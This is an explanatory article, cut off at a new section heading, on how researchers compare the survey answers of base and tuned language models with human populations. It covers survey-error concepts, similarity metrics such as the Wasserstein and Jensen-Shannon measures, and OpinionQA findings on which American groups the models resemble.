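# Whose Opinions Language Models Reproduce Before and After Tuning, Judged by Survey Methodology

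## Language models, their tuning, and how surveys estimate opinion

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers ask these models questions from opinion surveys and compare the answers with those of national populations and groups within them, mostly to find out whose views a model's output resembles. They use "opinion" to mean a pattern in a model's answers, without claiming that the model does or doesn't hold beliefs.

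GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from cross-national surveys, includes an item on whether divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. A national sample gives back a percentage for each option. To get the same thing from a model, a researcher shows it the question with lettered options and reads off the probability it assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. Both results are answer distributions, so one can lay them side by side. (Even here there is a catch. The list of answers includes "depends on the situation", with the pollsters' mark for a reply that respondents volunteer. Interviewers record that reply but do not offer it, whereas a model that receives the whole list sees a fourth option like any other.)

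Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, did this with 741 questions from the collection. They measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is zero when every answer falls on one option and highest when the options share them equally. The American public averaged 0.99. Meta's Llama 2 13B averaged 1.19 in its base form, which has only learned to predict text, and 0.51 in its chat form, which has been tuned into an assistant. The base model's answers were therefore somewhat more spread out than Americans' answers, and the chat model's were much more concentrated. The base model's answers were also closer to Americans' overall, at a distance of 0.37 compared with 0.53 for the chat model, where 0 is a perfect match.

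That ordering does not hold for every question. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, found base models more accurate on questions that divide people and instruction-tuned models more accurate where people largely agree, which would make sense if tuning makes a model's answers less varied. Spread alone is not enough to tell whose answers the tuned model now resembles, or which part of the tuning caused the change.

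### How developers make a base model and then tune it

Developers start by training a language model on a large amount of text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists the usual sources as Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages, plus code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Common Crawl makes up 85.3% of the three trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in Dolma, one of the few training collections open to inspection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the detailed composition of theirs private.

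During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a stretch of text. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. If seven writers in ten finish a sentence one way, the model predicts best by giving that ending a 70% probability. Sorensen and colleagues offer this as a reason to expect a base model to carry the spread of views in its training text, though they note that overfitting or cues in the wording may disturb the proportions. That spread depends on how much each person writes, so someone who posts every day counts for more than someone who never writes.

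A base model continues the text it is given instead of replying to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model of the same size, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. To get a survey answer from a base model, researchers therefore have to put the question in a document that would naturally continue with an answer, such as an interview transcript.

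Instruction tuning keeps the same prediction task but trains the model on example requests with good replies, so that it learns token by token to produce replies of that kind. Preference tuning works on whole replies. The model writes several replies to a request, and people or another model judge which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, that can score any reply. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards replies that score high. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse replies. Some developers add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and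 Lambert treats that stage as separate from the other two.

The distinction between instruction tuning and preference tuning matters for opinion research because the people who write example replies influence the model in the first, while the people who judge replies influence it in the second. Judges can also push a model away from an answer, which example replies don't do directly.

Many comparisons cannot separate the effects of the tuning stages. The "post-aligned" models in Sorensen and colleagues' study include two versions of the first Llama with instruction tuning only, a Gemma model with both kinds of tuning, Llama 2 Chat, labelled only as RLHF (which ordinarily begins with instruction tuning), and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose tuning is listed as unknown. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three matched pairs of newer models, again before all tuning and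 after all of it, and does not identify the stage at which variety is lost.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measure the effect of each training stage separately, on a simpler task. They told models to choose among options in stated proportions, for instance A seven times in ten and B three times, and made 200 calls per target. Their score is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the target. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers release every intermediate version, the score was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning (DPO) and 0.442 after the stage with checkable answers. Instruction tuning thus accounts for about two-fifths of the rise and preference tuning for slightly more. Mistral-7B's score also rose, from 0.20 to 0.45,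 although by its public description it had no RLHF. A Qwen model trained on trillions of extra tokens of ordinary, non-instruction text did no worse than its base, so more training alone does not explain the rise.

So preference tuning alone does not explain the narrowing. But the task involved letters and numbers in arbitrary proportions, so it cannot show which *opinions* a model narrows towards.

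### How a survey gets from a population to a number

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) documents one survey from start to finish. The target population, the people the survey aims to describe, was adults living in the United States outside institutions. Pew has no list of these adults, so it uses the Postal Service's address file as its sampling frame, the best available substitute for such a list. The file covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Since 2018, Pew has randomly selected households from the file and asked the adult with the next birthday in each to join a standing panel. For the February 2026 survey, it sampled 5,854 panelists, and 5,119 responded.

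That is a response rate of 87%. The cumulative rate, which also counts people who turned down the original invitation to the panel or have since dropped out, is 3%. In the August wave described in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 92% of sampled panelists responded, and the cumulative rate was again 3%.

Pew then weights the answers. Each panelist starts with a weight that reflects the probability of recruitment into the panel. Pew adjusts the weights until the sample matches known features of the population, then trims the most extreme ones. If w_h is the weight of respondent h and all the weights sum to 1, the estimate for an option is the sum of w_h over everyone who chose it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the source of the OpinionQA test set, uses this sum to compute its human answer distributions. Pew's margin of sampling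 error was ±1.6 percentage points. An unweighted simple random sample of 5,119 would have a margin of about ±1.4, so the weighting reduces precision slightly.

Each step can introduce its own errors, which survey researchers group under the name total survey error. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives the standard division into errors of representation (coverage, sampling and nonresponse) and errors of measurement, which include validity and processing errors. Any of these may be systematic, skewing results in the same direction each time, or variable.

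Suppose a headteacher uses the school's email list to survey parents about a later start to the school day. Parents who never gave an address cannot be included. This is coverage error, which exists before anyone draws a sample, as *TED-On* (2019) notes, following the survey methodologist Robert Groves. She writes to fifty families chosen at random, and her result has sampling error because another fifty would have given a somewhat different figure. Parents on early shifts, whom a later start would hurt, are too busy to reply, which causes nonresponse error. A parent who returns the form with this one question blank is a case of item nonresponse, while a parent who returns nothing is a case of unit nonresponse. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) attributes the harm from nonresponse to differences between those who answer and those who do not, so a 3% response rate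 is a warning of possible error but does not measure it.

The headteacher asks, "Do you agree that tired children deserve a later start?" People tend to agree with what a form puts in front of them, and this causes measurement error. *Big data, big problems* (2021) gives this tendency as one possible reason why large American surveys disagreed about vaccination rates, since one questionnaire let people say "yes" without claiming to have had the vaccine themselves. When the school secretary types up the replies and swaps two columns, that is processing error. If the headteacher tries to correct the results by counting her few early-shift replies double, she may add an adjustment error, because those few may be untypical.

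Pew's ±1.6 points covers sampling error and none of the rest.

### Setting the survey beside the model

Survey researchers have begun to apply this scheme to language models. A task force of their American association argues that it still applies but needs adapting (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*). The evidence on how to adapt it is patchy. *More Parameters Than Populations* (Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on language models in survey research and found that few test a model across several populations, languages or topics.

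| Part of a survey | Nearest counterpart in a model | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The reference population a researcher picks | The developer did not build the model to describe it |
| Sampling frame | Training text | It holds documents, not a list of people |
| Selection of the sample | Developers' collecting and filtering of text | Nobody knows a person's chance of inclusion |
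| Respondents | Repeated answers, or answers under different personas | One model produces them all |
| Item nonresponse | A refusal, or a reply that fits no option | A base model may simply miss the format |
| Question wording and order | Prompt format and order of options | Base and tuned models often need different prompts |
| Weighting | Averaging persona answers by population shares | There are no people to count |
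| Processing | Sorting free text into the options | Another model often does the sorting |

Some rows apply to language models better than others. The processing row applies almost literally. Grief-Albert and colleagues let models answer in free text and had another model assign each reply to an option. The second model's agreement with an expert was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The item nonresponse row fits less well. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), "no answer" on the web questionnaire means that someone skipped the question. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports invalid answers from 0.2% to 0.8% of the time for people and a much larger share for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, but a base model that produces other text instead of an answer has not declined the question.

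The sampling frame is the survey concept people most often apply to language models. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) likens coverage bias in training text to old worries about sampling frames. The comparison is a fair warning about missing voices, but it goes too far statistically, because a frame is defined relative to a population and a model has no defined target population. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) is more accurate in calling training corpora convenience samples with complex selection biases. Pew's weights start from each panelist's probability of recruitment, but no such probability exists for the author of a web page, so there is no basis for weighting the text or for reporting a valid margin of error for the public.

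Polling a language model also involves no respondents. Asking a model the same question five thousand times produces a stable average, but that average reflects only the model's own answer distribution. Often the answers hardly vary. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each pair of persona and question fifty times, and for 57% of the pairs it returned the same answer every time. Pew Research Center holds as a matter of principle that polling consists of asking real people for their views.

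Real people do take part in one step, preference tuning, where they judge the model's responses. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, propose treating RLHF as a survey of those judges. The idea is good but hard to apply because, on their reading of OpenAI's reports and product documents, developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose views went into the tuning.

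### Default, imitation and what a model ought to do

When people argue about "whose opinions" a model has, they often conflate three questions: whose answers it gives by default, when the prompt names no person or group; whose answers it can imitate on request; and whose answers it ought to give.

A model whose default answers match public opinion poorly can still imitate the public well, depending on how it is asked. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested two methods: models either played individual respondents, whose answers were then added up, or estimated the public's percentages directly. The test used 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, for the public as a whole and for six groups within it. When Olmo-3 32B played respondents, about 27% of the base model's answers would have had to change to match the human ones, against 43% of the tuned model's. An even split across the options also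 scores 27%, so the base model's advantage is less impressive than it looks, although it does beat the even split on a measure that gives credit for near misses. With direct estimates, the tuned model did better, at 19% against the base model's 22%. A tuned model may therefore hold fairly accurate information about public opinion that its own answers do not show.

No such figure settles what a model ought to do. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish a model that matches the spread of answers in a population, one that a user can steer to a given perspective, and one that lays out every reasonable answer in a single reply. They point out that the first kind would voice harmful opinions as often as the population does, and they ask which population a general-purpose assistant should match, without proposing an answer. These standards can also conflict. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*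 (2024) reports that, on contested yes-or-no questions, the base version of Llama 2 mostly took one side while the chat version mostly answered "both". The chat version is worse at imitating a divided public, but a user who wanted to hear the case for each side would probably consider it an improvement.

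## How a model's answers are compared with a population's

Most researchers who compare a model's answers with a population's follow some version of the procedure that *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from fifteen Pew surveys. One question asks how much people trust their spouse or partner to handle money responsibly, and offers "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much", "not at all" and "refused". The researcher letters the options A to E, in Pew's order, and records the model's probability for each letter. The researcher compares refusals separately, then divides each of the other four probabilities by their total, measures how far the result is from the weighted human answers, converts that distance into a score from 0 to 1, and averages the scores over all the questions.

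Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives an answer distribution of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. The other 0.40, which went to the refusal option and to tokens that are not option letters, does not affect the score. A model that gives the letters very little probability can therefore still get an answer distribution that looks complete.

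Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They end the prompt in mid-sentence, just after "my answer would be" and an opening bracket, so that little except an answer letter fits next. They tested an Anthropic model that had been through RLHF and further tuning on written principles. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. The model's figure is the probability of a letter, though, and the same model might look less lopsided if asked another way.

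### Letters, samples and stated percentages

Letter probabilities take little computation, since a single run of the model yields the whole distribution. The method assumes that the first token determines the answer, but tuned models often start with a phrase such as "My answer is", whose first token contains no answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) also describes practical obstacles. OpenAI's service returns probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens, so an unpopular option may have no reported probability. With a model that reasons before it answers, the researcher has to read the probabilities after the reasoning ends.

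The second method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If each reply is a single letter drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities, the counts converge on those probabilities, so sampling only adds noise. Sampling is more useful when the model replies in its own words. Grief-Albert and colleagues chose free-text replies because letter probabilities depend partly on an option's position in the list, though their main findings also held with letter probabilities. Sampled answers also depend on temperature, a setting that adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A high temperature evens them out, while a low one concentrates them on the most likely token. At zero, repeated answers are nearly always identical. Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 for the tuned models to encourage variety, but the replies still clustered together.

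Researchers can also ask the model to write down percentages, such as 25% for A and 20% for B. This assumes that the model has learned something about how people answer and can report it, but not that the model would answer in those proportions itself.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They first asked models to simulate a biased coin and gave the bias in the prompt. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were far from this bias, but the models came much closer when they wrote out thirty flips in one reply or stated the percentages. They then asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women answered political and cross-national questions and rated books. They again measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions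 to match.

GPT-4's error was 0.55 with letter probabilities, 0.28 with a sequence of thirty answers and 0.23 with stated percentages. An even split across the options scores 0.36, so GPT-4 did worse than that with letter probabilities and better with the other two methods. Flattening the letter probabilities without changing how they ranked the options reduced the error to 0.27. The letter probabilities therefore did contain information about which answers were popular, but they were far too concentrated. The same flattening reduced Llama 3 70B's error only from 0.50 to 0.47.

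A model that states percentages for a group is estimating what other people think, so those percentages are not necessarily the best measure of its own opinions. Meister and colleagues also gave people the same task of guessing how the groups had answered. On the questions that people attempted, the people's error was 0.25 and GPT-4's was 0.20. Nobody would take a person's estimate of Republican opinion as that person's own view. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, nevertheless treat stated percentages as the model's own opinion distribution, including when the prompt names no country. This avoids the over-concentration of letter probabilities but leaves unclear whose answers the model is describing.

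The method can also change which model scores best. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers using eight methods, ten models and four political surveys from the United States and Germany. They scored how well each set-up predicted individual respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. On German vote choice, the scores differed by more than 0.35 even among set-ups that beat randomly shuffled human answers. Stated percentages matched groups best. Letter probabilities were the least stable for the largest models when the experimenters reversed or relabelled the options. However, all ten models were tuned. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that sampling favours base models and stated percentages generally favour tuned ones, so a comparison of base and tuned models that uses only one method may be biased.

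### Committed answers and probabilities in a synthetic panel

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) shows how much can depend on the form of the answer. The study used up to 500 synthetic respondents, each defined by four characteristics such as age band, gender, region and education. They were given tick-all-that-apply questions, such as which events had happened to them in the past year or which issues mattered most. The model answered twice for each respondent, in separate calls. In one call it chose a list of options, and in the other it gave every option a probability from 0 to 100 that the respondent would tick it. The model writes these probabilities out as part of its answer. They are not token probabilities, and they describe one simulated person rather than a population.

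Six sets of questions put to several models gave 206 cases, each pairing one answer option with one model's panel of simulated respondents. When the respondents committed to an answer, 100 of the 206 cases showed no variation, with nobody choosing the option in 85 and everybody choosing it in 15. When they gave probabilities instead, all 206 cases varied. The options nobody chose included some that were common among real respondents. In two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, though 22.1% of real respondents reported a visit. In two of three models, no simulated German named immigration as an important issue, though 23% of real Germans did.

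A panel could pass this test and still be wrong about everything because, as Doudkin points out, an average of probabilities stays above zero as long as the probabilities are positive. The reduction in error is stronger evidence. Doudkin's main analysis keeps the three sets of questions for which the synthetic panel and the real sample cover the same population. On the two sets without a limit on the number of ticks, using probabilities reduced the average error per option by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons. Using the same temperature for both kinds of answer barely changed the difference in error.

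The German question allowed at most two choices out of sixteen, and the result reversed for two of the three models. Their probabilities added up to 620% and 760%, compared with 192% for real respondents' choices, because the probabilities were spread across many issues instead of concentrated on two. Scaling the totals down to what the question permits restored the advantage of probabilities.

A committed panel is so uniform because four characteristics do not distinguish many people, and the model gave nearly the same answer each time it received the same prompt. The 500 respondents produced only between 57 and 120 distinct prompts. If the model assigns a 20% probability to an emergency room visit for each of a hundred prompts, but always commits to the likelier answer, the panel reports no visits, while the average of the probabilities is 20%.

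Doudkin also asked the models for the population's percentages directly, with no personas. This missed by 6.3 points on average, compared with 12.4 for the committed panels, and did better in all nine comparisons. Matching a published total is therefore no evidence that the simulated people resemble real ones, since a model can match it without simulating anybody. (Doudkin has a commercial interest in synthetic panels and discloses it. The result counts against the way such panels are usually validated.)

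### The similarity score and a worked example

OpinionQA measures the difference between two answer distributions with the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD), also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a set of piles of earth at the numbers 1 to N, one pile for each option, WD is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the number of steps it moves. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a shortcut for ordered options, which is to add up the gaps between the two distributions' running totals at each option.

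The largest possible distance is N − 1, when everyone stands at one end and the model at the other. The similarity score for a question is therefore

1 − WD / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average of this over all the questions. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose people's answers to a four-option question split 40/30/20/10 per cent, while a model's answers split evenly. The running totals are 40, 70, 90 and 100 for the people and 25, 50, 75 and 100 for the model. The gaps of 15, 20, 15 and 0 points add up to 50, so the Wasserstein distance (WD) is 0.50. Dividing by 3, the largest distance possible with four options, gives 0.17, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.83.

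A second model always picks "a great deal", the most common human answer, so its running totals are all 100. The gaps from the human totals are 60, 30, 10 and 0, giving a WD of 1.00 and a score of 0.67.

A model that splits its answers evenly across the options can score well above one that always gives the most common answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the whole spread of answers, but it means that a high score need not indicate a shared view. On a question with ordered options, an even split never scores below 0.5, because even if everyone chooses the same end of the scale, the model's answers are on average only half the scale away.

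Two further models show that the score mixes the direction of opinion with its spread. One reverses the public's distribution and answers 10/20/30/40. It has exactly the right amount of disagreement but the opposite leaning, and it scores 0.67, the same as the model that always picks the favourite. The other always picks the second option, so its average position on the scale, 2.0, exactly matches the humans' average, but its answers have no spread. It scores 0.73. Nobody can tell from either score whether the direction or the spread is wrong.

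This matters particularly for tuned models, because they so often concentrate their answers. When a model's score falls after tuning, its answers may have moved towards another group's views or narrowed around the views it already reproduced. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* distinguishes these cases by sharpening each group's human answers until they fall mostly on the group's most popular option, then checking whether the model is closer to the sharpened answers than to the real ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, was closer to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates than to their real ones.

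### What other measures keep and discard

The Wasserstein distance treats a model's answers as less wrong the closer they are to the humans' answers. If every human answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always says "not at all" scores 0. Measures that ignore the order of the options treat the two models as equally wrong. However, the Wasserstein distance as used here assumes that all steps are the same size, so the gap between "a great deal" and "a fair amount" equals the gap between "not much" and "not at all". A final option such as "neither" also needs special treatment, and OpinionQA places it at the average of the others.

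Durmus and colleagues score similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute the distance, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two results. The distance is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it is always finite. It ignores the order of the answer options, so it suits questions whose options have no order, such as the item on the morality of divorce.

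That measure is built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a model's shares m and the humans' shares h, the KL divergence is the sum over options of m × log(m/h). *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) uses it in this direction to compare models with census answers. Swapping m and h changes the result, and makes it infinite if the model gives zero to an option some people choose. This would happen for every panel with an empty slot in Doudkin's study. KL values are hard to interpret. In *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), a simulated electorate gave Joe Biden 55.6% of the vote, compared with 58.9% in the real survey, and the KL divergence between the two was 0.0021.

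Here are the example's models under each measure, with logarithms to base 2:

| Model's answers (%) | Average position | Wasserstein score | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | KL, model to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/30/20/10, same as humans | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0/100/0/0 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| 100/0/0/0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| 10/20/30/40 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

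Of the four imperfect models, the one that splits its answers evenly ranks best under both similarity scores and KL. The measures rank the other three differently. The Jensen-Shannon measure penalizes concentrated answers much more heavily, so the model that reverses the public's distribution ranks above both models that always give one answer. The same model may score 0.67 in one paper and 0.61 in another because the papers use different measures.

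The choice of distance measure also affects the results of real comparisons. In the test by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the base models' answers beat an even split in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by the share of answers that would have to move.

A different method places models on a scale of voter ideology. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters, and used principal components analysis to find the single line along which people's answers differ most. Strong Democrats fall towards one end and strong Republicans towards the other. Each model then answered "support" or "oppose" to every question, at temperature zero, and was placed on the same line based on its answers.

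Placing models and voters on a single line preserves the direction of opinion and shows which voters a model is closest to. It discards the spread within a question, because a model that is 51% likely to say "support" counts the same as one that is 99% likely to. The line also captures only 32% of the variation in voters' answers. A liberal answer on health care and a conservative one on policing can cancel out and make a model look moderate. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore add a measure of how mixed each set of answers is, from 0 when all 46 answers lean the same way to 1 when they are evenly split. The median voter scores 0.79, while the average model scores 0.60, about the same as strong partisans.

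### Yardsticks that make a score readable

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 has an average similarity of 0.86 to the countries in the World Values Survey. This score means little without a baseline, since an even split would have scored 0.83 in the worked example.

A model's similarity to the public can be judged against the similarity between groups of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, each of 60 American demographic groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. This comparison is somewhat uneven, because the models' scores cover all topics and the partisan gap covers one especially divisive topic. Groups of people also have an advantage over models, because members of nearly every group disagree with one another, so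 the spread of their answers resembles the public's whichever way the group leans.

An even split shows what a model could score with no information about opinion. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) uses random answers for the same purpose. This baseline should be easy to beat, but several published results, including those from GPT-4's letter probabilities, do not beat it. It matters most for base models, whose answers can drift towards an even split for reasons unrelated to opinion. Another baseline puts all the probability on the option humans chose most often, which gave an error of 0.71 in Meister and colleagues' test. A model with an error close to that may capture the majority view but nothing about the minority.

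A model can't reasonably be expected to match a population more closely than two random halves of the human sample match each other. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) measured this benchmark for two attitude scales by repeatedly splitting the respondents at random and comparing the halves. On a scale measuring belief in a just world, the halves were 0.05 apart by Wasserstein distance, with a range of 0.02 to 0.09. Simulated data from many different model set-ups averaged 0.19 from the human data and ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. On a scale measuring gut feelings towards racial groups, the halves were 0.03 apart and the set-ups averaged 0.07. Most set-ups did clearly worse than a second human sample would have, but the best ones fell inside the human range. A researcher who tried many set-ups and published only the best one could therefore report an almost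 perfect match.

Split halves are, if anything, a lenient standard. The two halves differ by roughly twice as much as a perfect model would differ from the full sample, because each half has only half the respondents and both are noisy. Ahnert and colleagues use repeated samples of a third of the respondents in the same way. Sampling noise is a bigger problem for small groups. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, some demographic profiles rest on 15 real respondents and others on 350. With 15, a large distance may be mostly chance, so the study ranks its worst mismatches by the lower end of the confidence interval.

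A stricter test for a particular country or group is whether the model predicts its answers better than a guess that ignores the group. Liu and colleagues use the average human distribution across countries as that guess. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 with Chile, one of its highest results, yet the average human distribution was closer to Chile's. Doudkin ran a similar test on three narrow demographic groups in the United States whose results nobody had published. Assuming that each group answered like the whole country gave an average error of 7.0 points. The synthetic panels had an average error of 7.7 points, even when Doudkin used the more accurate of their two kinds of answer each time.

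## Which Americans base and tuned models resemble

OpenAI's early base models were closest in opinion to moderate and low-income Americans, while its later tuned models were closest to liberal and well-off ones. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* reported this in 2023 after comparing nine models with 60 groups of Americans on OpinionQA. The models are now obsolete, but the result still shapes the debate. The paper's tables support a narrower claim than "tuning makes models liberal".

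### The OpinionQA comparison

Four of the nine models were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The other five were tuned, the newest being OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The table gives two models' average similarity to each group's answers, on the 0-to-1 scale based on the Wasserstein distance.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Difference |
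|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| $30,000–$50,000 | 0.790 | 0.698 | −0.092 |
| $50,000–$75,000 | 0.784 | 0.702 | −0.082 |
| $75,000–$100,000 | 0.781 | 0.705 | −0.076 |
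| $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Text-davinci-003 was less similar than davinci to every group in the table, including liberals. Liberals became its best match because similarity to them fell by 0.053, while similarity to very conservative people fell by twice as much. The ranking of income groups reversed, with davinci's scores falling at each higher income level and text-davinci-003's rising. The best match by education went from people who had not finished high school to people with postgraduate degrees, and the best match by religion went from Roman Catholics to agnostics.

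These differences between groups are small beside the general fall. After tuning, only 0.016 separates the richest group from the poorest.

The general fall is probably due largely to how heavily text-davinci-003 concentrated its answers on single options. On approval of Joe Biden, the model gave more than 99% to approval, a higher share than among real Democrats. It matched the full spread of Democrats' answers less closely than davinci did (0.718 against 0.781), although comparing only each group's most common answer would have made it look highly representative of Democrats.

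According to the study's list of models, text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on code-davinci-002, a different model from davinci. The two columns are therefore not quite a before and after. Text-davinci-001 is a better comparison with davinci because it is the same size and OpenAI tuned it on demonstrations written by people, which is instruction tuning. Its similarity to moderates was 0.716, so most of the fall between the two columns already appears in this model. But the ranking had hardly changed. Moderates were still the best match, with liberals within 0.001, and the poorest group still matched better than the richest.

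The new ranking appears with text-davinci-002, whose best matches were liberals and people earning $100,000 or more. The study's list describes that model, too, as tuned on demonstrations only. If the description is right, the change in ranking did not need reinforcement learning, although the change of underlying model could also explain it. (OpenAI disclosed little about any of these models, and the study warns that its descriptions may be incomplete.)

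AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, did not show the same pattern as OpenAI's. It still most resembled moderates (0.804) and people earning under $30,000 (0.813), and it lost little similarity to any group. It may have shifted slightly to the left of j1-grande, since similarity to conservatives fell from 0.800 to 0.780 while similarity to liberals rose from 0.786 to 0.788.

That hint disappeared when the researchers shuffled the answer options and reran the test. AI21's tuned model was then closest to very conservative people (0.798) and less close to liberals (0.776). Text-davinci-003 kept its ranking, with liberals at 0.708 and very conservative people at 0.639. Its liberal tilt is therefore fairly robust by this study's standards, although *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* argues that such resemblances are largely an artefact.

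The study also reports that all the models poorly matched people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. Base models did match older people less well than younger people. For example, davinci scored 0.770 with people aged 65 and over and 0.795 with people under 30. Tuning nearly closed this gap by lowering the match with both age groups, to 0.698 and 0.700 for text-davinci-003.

GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, leans toward Democrats about as much as text-davinci-003. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated the OpinionQA scoring with GPT-4.1 and found a similarity of 0.709 to Democrats and 0.662 to Republicans, a difference of 0.047. The difference was 0.039 for text-davinci-003 and 0.012 for davinci. OpenAI has not released the base version of GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot measure how much of the 0.047 difference existed before tuning.

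### Asking for a persona, and looking topic by topic

Persona prompting might correct these mismatches, since a model that leans liberal by default could still answer as a conservative on request. The OpinionQA researchers tested this with 22 groups and 500 questions on which those groups often disagree. They indicated the group to the model in three ways: through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical reply, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever prompt brought the model closest to the group's real answers. This favors the models, because a researcher simulating people instead of surveying them would not have the real answers needed to choose the prompt.

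Every model except ada generally moved closer to the groups, but the gaps between groups remained.

| Model and type | As liberals | As moderates | As conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.828 | 0.860 | 0.845 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.838 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.773 | 0.755 | 0.748 |

Text-davinci-003 leaned towards liberals by default, yet it was the worst of these four models at answering as liberals. Davinci would have simulated a sample of liberals better, even though its default answers favoured moderates. A model's default resemblance to a group is therefore a poor guide to whether it can imitate that group.

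Some of the improvement in the base models has nothing to do with personas. The researchers also asked the same 500 questions with an instruction to read the question carefully and select one option, without naming any group. Davinci's similarity to the general public rose from 0.793 to 0.844, while text-davinci-002's barely changed, from 0.764 to 0.769. A base model apparently benefits from almost any text that makes clear a survey answer comes next, so not all of davinci's gain can be credited to what it learned about how liberals or conservatives think.

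The averages also hide differences between topics. The researchers sorted the questions into 23 topics. For each characteristic, such as income or religion, they found the group each model matched best overall and calculated the share of topics on which it also matched that group best. They then averaged these shares into a single score, where 1 would mean that a model resembled the same groups on every topic. Davinci scored 0.562 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.575, so they were about equally consistent, though they resembled different groups. Text-davinci-001 scored only 0.405. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the most liberal of the nine models, were closest to conservatives on religion.

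### Three model families on a scale of voters

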